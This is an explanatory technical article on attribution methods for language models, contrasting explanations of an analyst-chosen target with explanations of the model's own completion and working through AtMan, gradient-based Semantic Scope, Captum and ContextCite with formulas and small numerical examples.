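# Explaining a Chosen Target or the Model's Own Completion: "Local" and "Global" Explanations of a Language Model

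## What is being explained when a language model's output is attributed to its input?

Feature attribution methods are used to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. They give each part of the input a score for its influence on that output. The parts are pixels for an image classifier, and words or word fragments of the prompt for a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) mentions people who need such scores, such as a practitioner who wants to know whether the source document led a summarizer to invent a fact, or a safety researcher looking for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer. Before using any method, someone has to specify which output the scores should explain, and a language model has a great many possible outputs to choose from.

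### How a completion comes about

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model works with, a word or part of a word. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* splits "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, including two each for "Krusty" and "Krab", and gives GPT-5's vocabulary size as 200,000 tokens.

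In their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the text "So long and thanks for" as an example. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In a simplified vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the system picks one of these tokens, appends it to the input and runs the model again. If it picked "all", the next round gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the system picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The initial text is the prompt, and the added text is the completion.

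There are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt and model yield the same completion. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the example about a third of completions would begin with "the". Jurafsky and Martin note that large language models mostly use some form of sampling, because text from greedy decoding tends to be generic and repetitive.

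The probability of a whole string follows from the probabilities of its steps. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a string of *T* tokens, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the tokens of *y* that come before position *t*. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For "all the" after "So long and thanks for", that gives 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The formula is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. The product is the probability that the completion *begins* with *y*. Getting the probability that the completion is exactly *y* requires also multiplying by the probability of the end-of-sequence token, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) does in its definition of a language model. The score for a short target such as "all the" normally omits that last factor, so it covers every completion that starts that way.

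### Loss and teacher forcing

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms. The loss of a string is its negative log-probability. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, this equals the sum of the losses of the string's tokens. The loss is near zero when the model assigns the string a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

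Suppose the prompt is "The cat climbed the", the string is "oak tree", and each word is one token. In this invented example, the model gives "oak" a probability of 0.10 and gives "tree" a probability of 0.90 after "oak". The loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30 for "oak" and −ln 0.90 = 0.11 for "tree". These add up to a loss of 2.41 for the string, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09. Nearly all of the loss comes from "oak", since "tree" is easy to predict after it.

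This calculation works even if the model would have written something else, such as "stairs". To score "oak tree", one feeds "oak" to the model as if the model had just generated it and reads off the probability of "tree". This is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens in place of its own guesses. In attribution, teacher forcing means one can compute a loss for any string, including one the model would almost never write.

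Training code usually averages the loss over tokens, but the sum is more natural in attribution because it is the loss of the whole string. For a single fixed string, the choice hardly matters, because averaging divides every attribution score by the same number of tokens and so preserves their order. It does matter when comparing scores across strings of different lengths.

### Attribution maps

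*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Meta's open-source explanation library, defines an attribution method in terms of a function that takes an input with *d* parts and returns one number. The method assigns a score to each part, and the list of scores is called an attribution map. For language models, the number is typically the log-probability of some string, which is the loss with its sign reversed. Most methods either perturb the input or take gradients.

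A perturbation method changes the input and watches the score. In its simplest version, feature ablation, the analyst swaps one part of the input for a replacement, the baseline, and records how far the log-probability falls, or equivalently how far the loss rises. With more invented numbers for the cat:

| Prompt | p("oak") | p("tree" after "oak") | Loss of "oak tree" | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
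| The cat climbed the | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.41 | |
| The cat **saw** the | 0.02 | 0.90 | 4.02 | 1.61 |
| The **boy** climbed the | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2.63 | 0.22 |

So "climbed" gets a score of 1.61 and "cat" a score of 0.22. The scores also depend on the replacements. If "squirrel" had replaced "cat", the loss might have gone down, and "cat" would have had a negative score.

Ablating one part at a time can miss interactions. If a prompt states the same fact twice, removing either statement may change very little, so both get low scores even though the fact was decisive. Shapley values, a method from game theory, address this by averaging a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts. This takes many calls to the model, and *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates at least a couple of hundred for one explanation. Perturbed text can also be unnatural. Miglani and colleagues point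 out that changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" produces a city that does not exist in Florida, which may affect the model's output. Their library therefore lets users group tokens and choose sensible replacements, such as another city. An advantage of perturbation is that it needs only the model's probabilities, not access to its internals, although some commercial services do not return even the probabilities.

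Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input number changes slightly. Tokens are not numbers, so the method works on their embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent them, and then combines the results into one attribution score per token.

Plain gradients can miss an input's effect on the output, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows with a function of one variable. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline input (for text, embeddings of all zeros) to the real input. The resulting scores add up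 to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on the baseline.

Neither family is clearly better. In their survey *From Understanding to Utilization*, Luo and Specia (2024) criticize perturbation methods for treating the parts of an input as independent, and Integrated Gradients for the computation it needs to work well. More important here, both families need a function that returns a single number.

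### From a list of classes to every possible string

Attribution methods were first developed for classifiers, where the number to be explained is easy to find. The image classifier in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* computes a score for each of 1,000 classes. An attribution map explains one of those scores, and the chapter's notation marks the class with a superscript on the map. The usual choice is the class with the highest score, such as "greyhound", at 35%, for a photograph of a dog. One could also compute a map for any of the other classes, for instance to investigate why the classifier did not choose another breed.

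Nobody can do that for a language model, because its possible outputs are all the strings built from its vocabulary. With 200,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> strings of exactly six tokens, and strings can be longer. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) treats the set of strings as infinite and gives this as the reason for modelling text one token at a time, because a distribution over the next token is far easier to handle than one over infinitely many strings.

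*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* takes the opposite view and calls a language model just a classifier whose classes are tokens. After "Is this the Krusty Krab?" the top class is "No", at about 36%, and one can compute Shapley values for "No" as one would for "greyhound". This is right for a single step, but the post also tells readers to pick the class beforehand, so a target is still needed. A completion also has many steps. If the question has eight tokens and the answer has six, there are 48 scores, one for each pair of input and output tokens, and someone must decide whether and how to combine them.

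Nguyen builds his argument on a further difference between image classifiers and language models. Each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, whereas an image classifier's label is never added to the image. Every token of a completion except the last is therefore first an output and then an input. If the first token is "No", for example, it is the output to be explained at the first step, and it may help explain the output at the second.

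A language model can be used as an ordinary classifier. Jurafsky and Martin do this by ending a prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", ignoring every other token. This again gives a short list of classes, but only because the person who wrote the prompt chose them.

The influence of a detail in a prompt can only be defined relative to a target output. In an example by Miglani and colleagues, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with "His personal interests include". They computed Shapley values for several details of the prompt, with three hobbies as targets. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking, so it made golfing more likely and the other two less likely.

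### Two answers

Miglani and colleagues write that there are "numerous choices" of target, and their library supports several. It can explain a string the user supplies, scored by its summed log-probability, or, if the user supplies none, the most likely string the model generates. It also accepts other functions of the next-token distribution, such as its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Most work on language models uses the first two options, under various names.

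A *chosen-target explanation* is an attribution map for a token or string that the analyst picked, whether or not the model produced it. An *own-completion explanation* takes the text the model generated as its target. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) gives own-completion explanations, scoring parts of the input by how much the output changes when those parts are changed. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does too, computing a map for each generated token and averaging the maps. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) falls between the two types, because its target is a subset of the sentences in the model's response, selected by the analyst.

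*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "local" from "global" explanations and introduces AtMan, a perturbation method that turns down the model's attention to one input token at a time. Deiseroth and colleagues call an explanation "local" when its target is a class the analyst has in mind. To get a "global explanation", they replace that target with a completion of a certain length and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. They write that the resulting map "could then be interpreted rather abstract as the model's general focus."

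## How is a prediction explained for a chosen target?

AtMan uses the same algorithm to explain a chosen target and the model's own completion, so the chosen-target case shows all of it. AtMan intervenes in the model's computation and leaves the prompt's text unchanged, unlike the earlier example, which ablated "climbed" and "cat".

### How attention works

AtMan applies to transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, the attention mechanism adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. For example, it adds information about burgers to the vector for "and" in "burgers and".

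The amount of information that flows from position *b* to position *a* depends on a query vector for *a* and a key vector for *b*. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, is the attention score. A softmax turns all the scores for *a* into weights that add up to one. The network uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and passes the result to position *a*. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

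The scores of one head form a matrix *H*, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. AtMan changes column *i*, which contains every score that controls how much that head attends to token *i*.

### The algorithm

Suppose the prompt *x* has *n* tokens and the analyst has chosen the target *y*, which has *T* tokens. AtMan first runs the model normally and computes the loss of the target. With θ for the model's parameters, this is

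$$L^{y}(x,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the same loss as in the "oak tree" example, again with teacher forcing.

Next, AtMan suppresses token *i*. In every head *u* of every layer, it multiplies column *i* of the attention scores by 1 − *f* before the softmax:

$$\widetilde{H}_{u} = H_{u} \circ (\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{f}^{\,i}).$$

Here **1** is a matrix of ones, **f**<sup>*i*</sup> is a matrix with *f* in column *i* and zeros elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Deiseroth and colleagues set *f* = 0.9, which shrinks the scores in column *i* to a tenth of their size and leaves the other columns unchanged. A negative *f* would enlarge the scores and so amplify the token.

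AtMan then runs this altered model, written θ<sub>−*i*</sub>, and computes the loss again. The rise in loss is the score of token *i*, and the scores of all *n* tokens form the attribution map:

$$\mathcal{E}(x,y) = (I_1, \ldots, I_n), \qquad I_i = L^{y}(x,\theta_{-i}) - L^{y}(x,\theta).$$

Making a map takes one normal run and *n* altered runs. For targets of several tokens, the paper's equation sums the loss over tokens, but its text describes an average. This difference doesn't change the order of the scores for a fixed target.

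The notation θ<sub>−*i*</sub> comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model would differ if it had been trained without a given example. Deiseroth and colleagues present the change in attention as an approximation to this, but they don't show that the two are close. The calculation doesn't depend on the approximation, and the score is simpler to read as the effect of reducing attention to one token in a fixed model.

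In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The loss starts at 1.72, a probability of about 0.18. AtMan suppresses each token in turn, and "burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2. If that score is the rise in loss, as the definition implies, the probability of "fries" drops to about one in eight million, lower than a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would give. This drop seems larger than suppressing one word should cause, because "Ben likes to eat … and" still suggests food.

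A score of *s* means that suppressing the token divides the target's probability by *e*<sup>*s*</sup>, so a negative score means that suppression makes the target more likely. Aleph Alpha, where several of the paper's authors worked, offers AtMan explanations as a service, and an older edition of its documentation gives scores for two similar prompts. For "I am French. My favourite food is" and the target "cheese", "French" scores 1.214, so suppressing it cuts the probability of "cheese" to about 30% of what it was. When the first sentence is "I am French and a programmer" and the target is "pizza", "French" scores −1.025, so suppressing it makes "pizza" about 2.8 times as likely. Aleph Alpha's *Explainability*, the current version of the page, also concludes that "French" counted against "pizza". The model had produced both targets, but the scores would be the same if an analyst had typed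 them in.

### What suppression does to a token

Multiplying an attention score by 0.1 moves it towards zero but doesn't remove the token, because the softmax gives each token a weight proportional to *e* raised to its score. A token with a score of zero still has a weight proportional to *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1. Only a score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero, as Deiseroth and colleagues note in an appendix.

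Moving a score towards zero therefore reduces the token's weight if the score was positive and increases it if the score was negative. The table shows this with invented scores for one position that draws on three tokens. Each row changes only the score of its own token.

| Token | Score | Normal weight | Weight after multiplying by 0.1 | Weight after adding ln 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 87.6% | 32.1% | 41.3% |
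| B | 1 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| C | −2 | 0.6% | 3.5% | 0.06% |

Multiplication is meant to suppress token C, but it makes the token's weight about six times as large. The weight was small to begin with, so this may not matter much in a single head, but AtMan applies the same multiplication in every head and layer.

The result also depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding the same number to all the scores in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so scores of 13, 11 and 8 would give the normal weights in the table. But multiplying A's score by 0.1 would then take it from 13 to 1.3, far below the other two, and A's weight would drop to about 0.006% instead of 32.1%. Two networks that give identical outputs for every input could therefore get different AtMan maps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's paper on Integrated Gradients treats this as a defect in an attribution method, because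 the map then depends on how the network is built as well as what it computes.

The additive method in the last column of the table avoids both problems. Adding ln 0.1, or about −2.3, to a score multiplies the token's share by 0.1 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, whatever the sign of the score. Deiseroth and colleagues tried this method on photographs. It did slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed one token at a time, and slightly worse when they suppressed groups of similar tokens together. They kept multiplication in the final version of AtMan, which suppresses groups.

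Unlike the paper's equations, the commercial version adds the logarithm of a factor of 0.1 to the scores by default, according to Aleph Alpha's *Explanation*, the reference page for the service. Users can switch to multiplication, but the service then first shifts the scores by their minimum, presumably so that none of them is negative. AtMan maps from the service and from the paper's equations are therefore calculated differently, and someone reporting a map should say which one they used.

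Two later methods also add to the attention scores, but they learn the amount instead of fixing it in advance. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) gives each prompt token a single number, which is added to its attention scores in all heads and layers. The method adjusts these numbers to make a target token more likely and uses their sizes as attribution scores. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with AtMan, learns an additive mask that picks out the tokens in a model's written reasoning that matter for a correct answer.

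There is good evidence that attention scores control what a model writes. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a long prompt containing three messages with contradictory passwords, and when asked for the password, it answered with the first. As they gradually raised the attention scores of the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer switched to it. Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* suppresses attention instead. Its example model continues "I like soccer and basketball. Today I will play" with "soccer", but with "basketball with my friends" when "soccer" is suppressed.

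Deiseroth and colleagues suppress a token partially because masking it completely always gave worse maps in their tests on a sample of photographs. They chose *f* = 0.9 from the same tests and also used it for text, though they say other values might suit other uses. They also found that changing a single layer worked less well than changing all of them. They hypothesize that this is because transformers have skip connections, which carry each position's vector past the attention step, so information about a token survives unless the suppression acts in many places.

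Suppressing "Palm Coast" has an advantage over replacing it, because nobody has to find a substitute and the prompt never mentions a city that doesn't exist. Deiseroth and colleagues add that AtMan avoids the unusual inputs that masking creates, because it leaves the value vectors unchanged. This is only partly convincing because, although the input is normal, the model was never trained with every head making less use of one word.

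### When the same information appears twice

Like ablation, suppressing one token at a time fails when other tokens carry the same information. For example, Deiseroth and colleagues used MAGMA, a language model that also accepts images and divides each one into a 12 by 12 grid of patches, with one token per patch. In a photograph of a panda, many patches show parts of the animal. If AtMan suppresses one of them, the model can still recognize the panda from the rest, so the loss for "panda" may hardly change.

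The final version of AtMan therefore suppresses similar tokens together. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two tokens' embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If *s*<sub>*ik*</sub> is the similarity between tokens *i* and *k*, then computing the score of token *i* means multiplying the attention scores in column *k* by

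$$m_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 - f\,s_{ik} & \text{if } s_{ik} \geq 0.7, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is a simplified form of the paper's equation. With *f* = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.1 for token *i* itself and 0.28 for a token with similarity 0.8. A token with similarity 0.69 keeps its full scores.

The paper illustrates this with three perturbations of the panda photograph: one patch alone, the same patch with its similar neighbours, and an unrelated patch with its own neighbours. It then compares the complete maps with and without the similarity step. In its example photographs, suppressing one patch at a time only occasionally marks the object and often marks a patch at the edge of the image. The edge marks disappear when AtMan suppresses similar patches together.

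Each panda patch's score now reflects what happens when much of the panda fades at once, so many patches can have high scores for the same reason. The scores show the animal clearly, but they no longer measure what each patch contributes by itself, and adding them up would count the same effect many times.

Similarity is also a weaker guide to redundancy in text. AtMan computes it once, from the embeddings that enter the first layer, before the model has used any context. This catches a repeated word but can easily miss two sentences that state the same fact in different words. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that similarities from a separate text model might work better for language. In Aleph Alpha's service, the similarity step is off unless the user sets a threshold. Shapley values don't need a similarity measure, but they take far more runs of the model.

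For longer texts, AtMan can suppress a whole clause or sentence at once. Deiseroth and colleagues split an employment contract of around 500 tokens into about 50 pieces, at punctuation marks and the word "and". When they asked for the hourly pay, with the target "$10.00", AtMan highlighted the piece about wages. When they asked which country the contract was based on, with the target "United States", it highlighted the piece that mentions the laws of Michigan. The authors selected these few examples, but the second shows that a target doesn't have to appear in the prompt for AtMan to find the text that supports it.

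### One input, several maps

In the contract example, both the question and the target changed from one map to the next. Deiseroth and colleagues use images to vary only the target. They keep the photograph and the prompt "This is a picture of" the same, and compute separate maps for different objects in it. AtMan highlights a different region for each object.

In the algorithm, the target *y* affects only which output probabilities AtMan reads. AtMan suppresses the same tokens to the same degree whatever the target. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so if the targets are single tokens, the same *n* + 1 runs that explain "fries" can also explain "salad" or "beer". The analyst looks up the new target's probability in each run and repeats the subtraction.

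Targets of more than one token need extra computation. To score "onion rings", the model has to process "onion" before it can give a probability for "rings", which a run for "french fries" doesn't do. The prompt comes before the target, so its computation is the same for both and can be reused. Aleph Alpha's service returns one map for the whole target by default, or a separate map for each target token on request.

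The runs also contain predictions at every position within the prompt, and an analyst who looks only at the map for the final answer may miss the step where the model used the relevant part of the input. In one example, a model counts the animals in a picture and answers "two". The map that highlights the animals is the one for the word "animals" in the question, not the one for the answer. In another, a model names the colour of a bathtub, and the map for "white" marks "tub" and "color" in the question along with an edge of the tub in the picture. Deiseroth and colleagues say such maps work best when the target is more than a yes or no.

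### The gradient counterpart

Another approach measures how sensitive the target is to a very small change in each token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version Semantic Scope, which explains the logit of a single next token, not its probability. A variant in the same paper, Fisher Scope, explains the whole next-token distribution.

Let *h* be the vector at the last position after the final layer. The model computes the logit of the target token *y* as the dot product of *h* and a fixed vector *w*<sub>*y*</sub>, so *z*<sub>*y*</sub> = *w*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*h*. Let *e*<sub>*i*</sub> be the embedding of prompt token *i*, and let *J*<sub>*i*</sub> = ∂*h*/∂*e*<sub>*i*</sub> be the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that shows how each number in *h* responds to each number in *e*<sub>*i*</sub>. The score of token *i* is

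$$\text{Influence}_i = \left\lVert w_y^{\top} J_i \right\rVert_2 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. In other words, the score is the length of the gradient. Moving the embedding by a small distance ε, in whichever direction has the most effect, changes the logit by about ε times this score.

Like AtMan, Semantic Scope gives a different map when the target changes. In an example with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, it traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

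The scores aren't interchangeable with AtMan's, though. A length is never negative, so a Semantic Scope score doesn't show whether a token supports the target or counts against it. "French" could get a high score for both "cheese" and "pizza". The direction with the most effect also may not point towards any real word's embedding. Like any plain gradient, Semantic Scope can miss a token whose effect has levelled off.

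Integrated Gradients was meant to solve that last problem, but Liu and colleagues found that it created another. In the "Columbia" example, it gave most of the credit to tokens near the start of the text. Near the all-zero end of the method's path, where the input is unlike any text, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. Liu and colleagues link this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to give the first tokens a lot of attention regardless of their content. Their diagnosis is plausible because they inspected the gradients along the path. But they also assume that "Columbia" is the right answer, which is partly a judgement of what looks sensible to a reader.

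### What the maps cost

The two methods scale differently with the number of targets. A gradient method runs the model forward once, then runs one backward pass for each target, tracing derivatives from the output back to the input. Each backward pass scores all the prompt tokens for that target.

| Method | One single-token target | *k* single-token targets |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | *n* + 1 forward passes | *n* + 1 forward passes |
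| Semantic Scope | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 forward and *k* backward passes |

Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass on one of their examples. At those speeds, running one pass at a time, AtMan would take about 2.1 seconds for a 30-token prompt, compared with 0.1 seconds for Semantic Scope. AtMan would be faster only with more than about 77 targets. Running several passes in parallel saves time, and suppressing whole sentences reduces the number of passes. Aleph Alpha's service aims for around 30 pieces by default.

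AtMan's main advantage is that it uses less memory than gradient-based methods, whose backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Deiseroth and colleagues compared it with a gradient-based method designed for transformers. AtMan needed one to three seconds of computation to explain a whole image, roughly ten times as long as the gradient method, but used little more memory than an ordinary run. The gradient method needed more than twice as much memory, and with a 34-billion-parameter model it didn't fit on an 80-gigabyte graphics card. Liu and colleagues consider the overhead of their own backward pass negligible because they compute derivatives only for the input embeddings, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters.

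Unlike ordinary ablation, AtMan needs access to the model's internals, so users can run it on a closed model only if the provider offers it, as Aleph Alpha does.

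## How is the model's own completion explained?

To get AtMan's "global" explanation, the analyst runs the model on the prompt and appends its completion to the prompt as the target *y*. The rest of the algorithm is the same as for a chosen target.

AtMan uses teacher forcing to feed the model its original completion every time, even though the model might write something else with "burgers" suppressed. It records only the probability of each token in that completion, so a score shows how much less likely the exact completion becomes, not what the model would have written instead.

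As an example, Deiseroth and colleagues give MAGMA a picture followed by "This is a painting of" and let the model finish the sentence. A row of maps under the generated words shows relevance accumulating on the picture as the caption grows. A single map for the finished caption would not show which words depended on which parts of the picture.

### A sum of single-token maps

If the loss is a sum over tokens, the map for a completion is exactly the sum of the maps for its single tokens. To see this, write ℓ<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) for the loss of the completion's *t*-th token, given the prompt and the completion tokens before it:

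$$\ell_t(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss of the whole completion is the sum of these terms, so the score of prompt token *i* is

$$I_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_{-i}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell_t(\theta_{-i}) - \ell_t(\theta)\big].$$

Each term in square brackets is the ordinary chosen-target score that token *i* would get if the analyst chose *y*<sub>*t*</sub> as the target and placed the earlier completion tokens after the prompt. In the "oak tree" example, replacing "climbed" with "saw" raised the loss by 1.61. All of the increase came from "oak", because the probability of "tree" after "oak" didn't change.

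Feature ablation, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also give a sum of functions a score equal to the sum of the scores for each function. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* uses this property to adapt a Shapley method that gives a separate map for every output token. Adding up the maps gives the map for the summed log-probability. Semantic Scope doesn't have this property, because its scores are lengths of vectors, and the length of a sum of vectors can be smaller than the sum of their lengths.

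Adding up the maps also loses information, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. In the example about Dave the lawyer, the scores of "Palm Coast" for golfing, hiking and cooking were 1.08, −0.88 and −0.27, which add up to −0.07. If a completion listed all three hobbies with those scores, its map would show Dave's city as almost irrelevant, although the city mattered a good deal for two of them.

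### Length and filler words

The sum also depends on how many tokens the completion has and how many of them are filler. Suppose a prompt contains a one-token name, A, and a one-token instruction to be friendly, B. The model writes a three-token answer that ends with the name, then adds three more tokens, "Hope that helps". The table gives invented figures for the rise in loss.

| Completion token | Suppressing A | Suppressing B |
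|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| **Total for the answer** | **3.3** | **2.0** |
| "Hope" | 0 | 0.6 |
| "that" | 0 | 0.6 |
| "helps" | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Total for the completion** | **3.3** | **3.8** |

A leads if the completion stops after the answer, and B leads if it includes the last three words. With two filler tokens, A would still lead, 3.3 to 3.2. The model uses the name the same way in both cases.

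Averaging the loss over tokens, as the text of the AtMan paper describes, doesn't solve this. A would still lead at first, by 1.10 to 0.67, and B would still lead at the end, by 0.63 to 0.55.

Both totals are correct, and over six tokens B did more than A to make this text likely. But a reader who takes the map as the model's "general focus" would expect it to reflect how the model dealt with the prompt, and here part of it reflects a polite closing phrase. The analyst can also change the result by cutting the completion short. Deiseroth and colleagues mention a completion "of a certain length" without saying how to choose it. Their text benchmark gives little guidance, because its reference answers average only 3.4 tokens.

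The length of a completion could greatly affect comparisons between attribution maps. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers in up to 400 tokens. They computed one map for the summed log-probability of the answer and another for that of the explanation, then measured how similarly the two maps ranked the prompt tokens. On one set of questions, the average rank correlation for an 8-billion-parameter model was 0.18 with one attribution method and 0.42 with another, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

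Admoni and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign that the explanation draws on different parts of the prompt than the answer did. That may be right, but an explanation of several sentences contains many connecting words that a short answer lacks, and these could cause some of the disagreement. Dividing by the number of tokens wouldn't remove this effect, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

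One possible remedy is to skip tokens with little meaning. Admoni and colleagues exclude punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise, but they describe this as a way to focus on meaningful *inputs*. This cleans up the map of the prompt but leaves the completion's own commas and line breaks in the target. The analyst could easily apply the same list to the completion, since the map is a sum and unwanted terms can be dropped without running the model again. The list still wouldn't exclude "Hope that helps", and to make one that did, someone would have to decide which words count as content.

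Another remedy is to explain only part of the completion. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) defines this for any run of consecutive tokens, called a statement, and scores the statement's probability given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. For AtMan, this means adding up the single-token maps over the statement only. If the analyst selects the third token in the table, A leads by 3.0 to 0.1. The result is partly a chosen-target explanation because the analyst chooses which of the model's words to explain.

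### One function for both kinds of target

The two kinds of explanation are similar enough that Captum, the library from Miglani and colleagues' paper, computes both with one function. The target is an optional argument, according to the function's reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*, and the model generates one if the user leaves it out. By default, the model generates up to 25 new tokens without sampling, according to Captum's source code. The default explanation of a long answer therefore covers only its first 25 tokens, and a different limit could change which part of the prompt gets the highest attribution score.

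The function returns one score per prompt token for the whole target and, with most methods, a separate set of scores for each target token. In a Captum tutorial, the prompt has 18 tokens and the target has 15, so the function returns 18 scores for the whole target and 270 for the individual target tokens. The separate scores are useful when the overall scores look odd. In the tutorial, the prompt is about where Dave lives and what he does, and the target is a list of hobbies, but Integrated Gradients gives "lives" the highest overall score. The separate scores would show which target tokens are responsible.

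The function explains log-probabilities unless the user asks for plain probabilities. The sum rule does not apply to plain probabilities, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The result records the target's tokens but not whether the user or the model supplied them, and the tutorial confuses the two. Llama 2 continues the prompt about Dave's interests with "travel, golf, and hiking. Dave is a", but the tutorial then computes a map for "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family", which it calls the previously generated output. The map is therefore a chosen-target explanation presented as an own-completion one. Perhaps someone changed the model without updating the text, since the tutorial names the 7-billion-parameter version and its code loads the 13-billion-parameter one. The tutorial attributes the mostly positive scores to the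 model's confidence in generating the target by itself, which assumes that the model generated the target.

A later example in the tutorial leaves the target out. The prompt contains four labelled film reviews and a fifth for the model to label, and Captum explains the label that the model generates. All four examples make the correct label, "Positive", less likely.

### ContextCite

Suppressing or deleting each part of a long document separately takes many runs. ContextCite needs fewer runs to explain a response that a model wrote from a context, such as a news article. It scores each sentence of the context.

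Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that *cause* a statement from sentences that *support* it, and they use ContextCite to look for the causes. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence in the context supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it.

For a context of *d* sentences, the method works as follows:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences. A vector *v* records the selection, with *v*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it goes. Every selection is equally likely, so on average half the context disappears.
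2. Compute *p*(*v*), the probability of the original response given the remaining sentences and the user's question.
3. Convert the probability to *g*(*v*) = ln[*p*(*v*) / (1 − *p*(*v*))], which can take any value and so suits a regression better than a number between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this *n* times, and fit a linear formula that predicts *g*(*v*) from the sentences that remain.

The fit minimizes

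$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g(v^{(j)}) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i^{(j)}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|,$$

and the weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of sentence *i*. The fitted formula is called a surrogate model, because it stands in for the language model when one wants to predict the effect of deleting sentences. For a long response, *p*(*v*) is tiny and *g*(*v*) is almost the same as the log-probability. A weight is then roughly the average fall in log-probability when sentence *i* disappears, taken over many versions of the context.

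The term with λ penalizes large weights and sets most weights to zero, a technique known as LASSO. This lets ContextCite work with few runs. In one example, Llama 3 answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 random deletions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can estimate them well if only a few sentences matter. Here two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

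In that example, deleting both sentences lowered the score by about as much as the two separate deletions combined, as a linear formula assumes. This assumption fails when two sentences state the same fact, but ContextCite still does better in that case than deleting one sentence at a time, which would miss both. Random deletion removes both sentences in about a quarter of the runs, so each gets about half the credit before the penalty.

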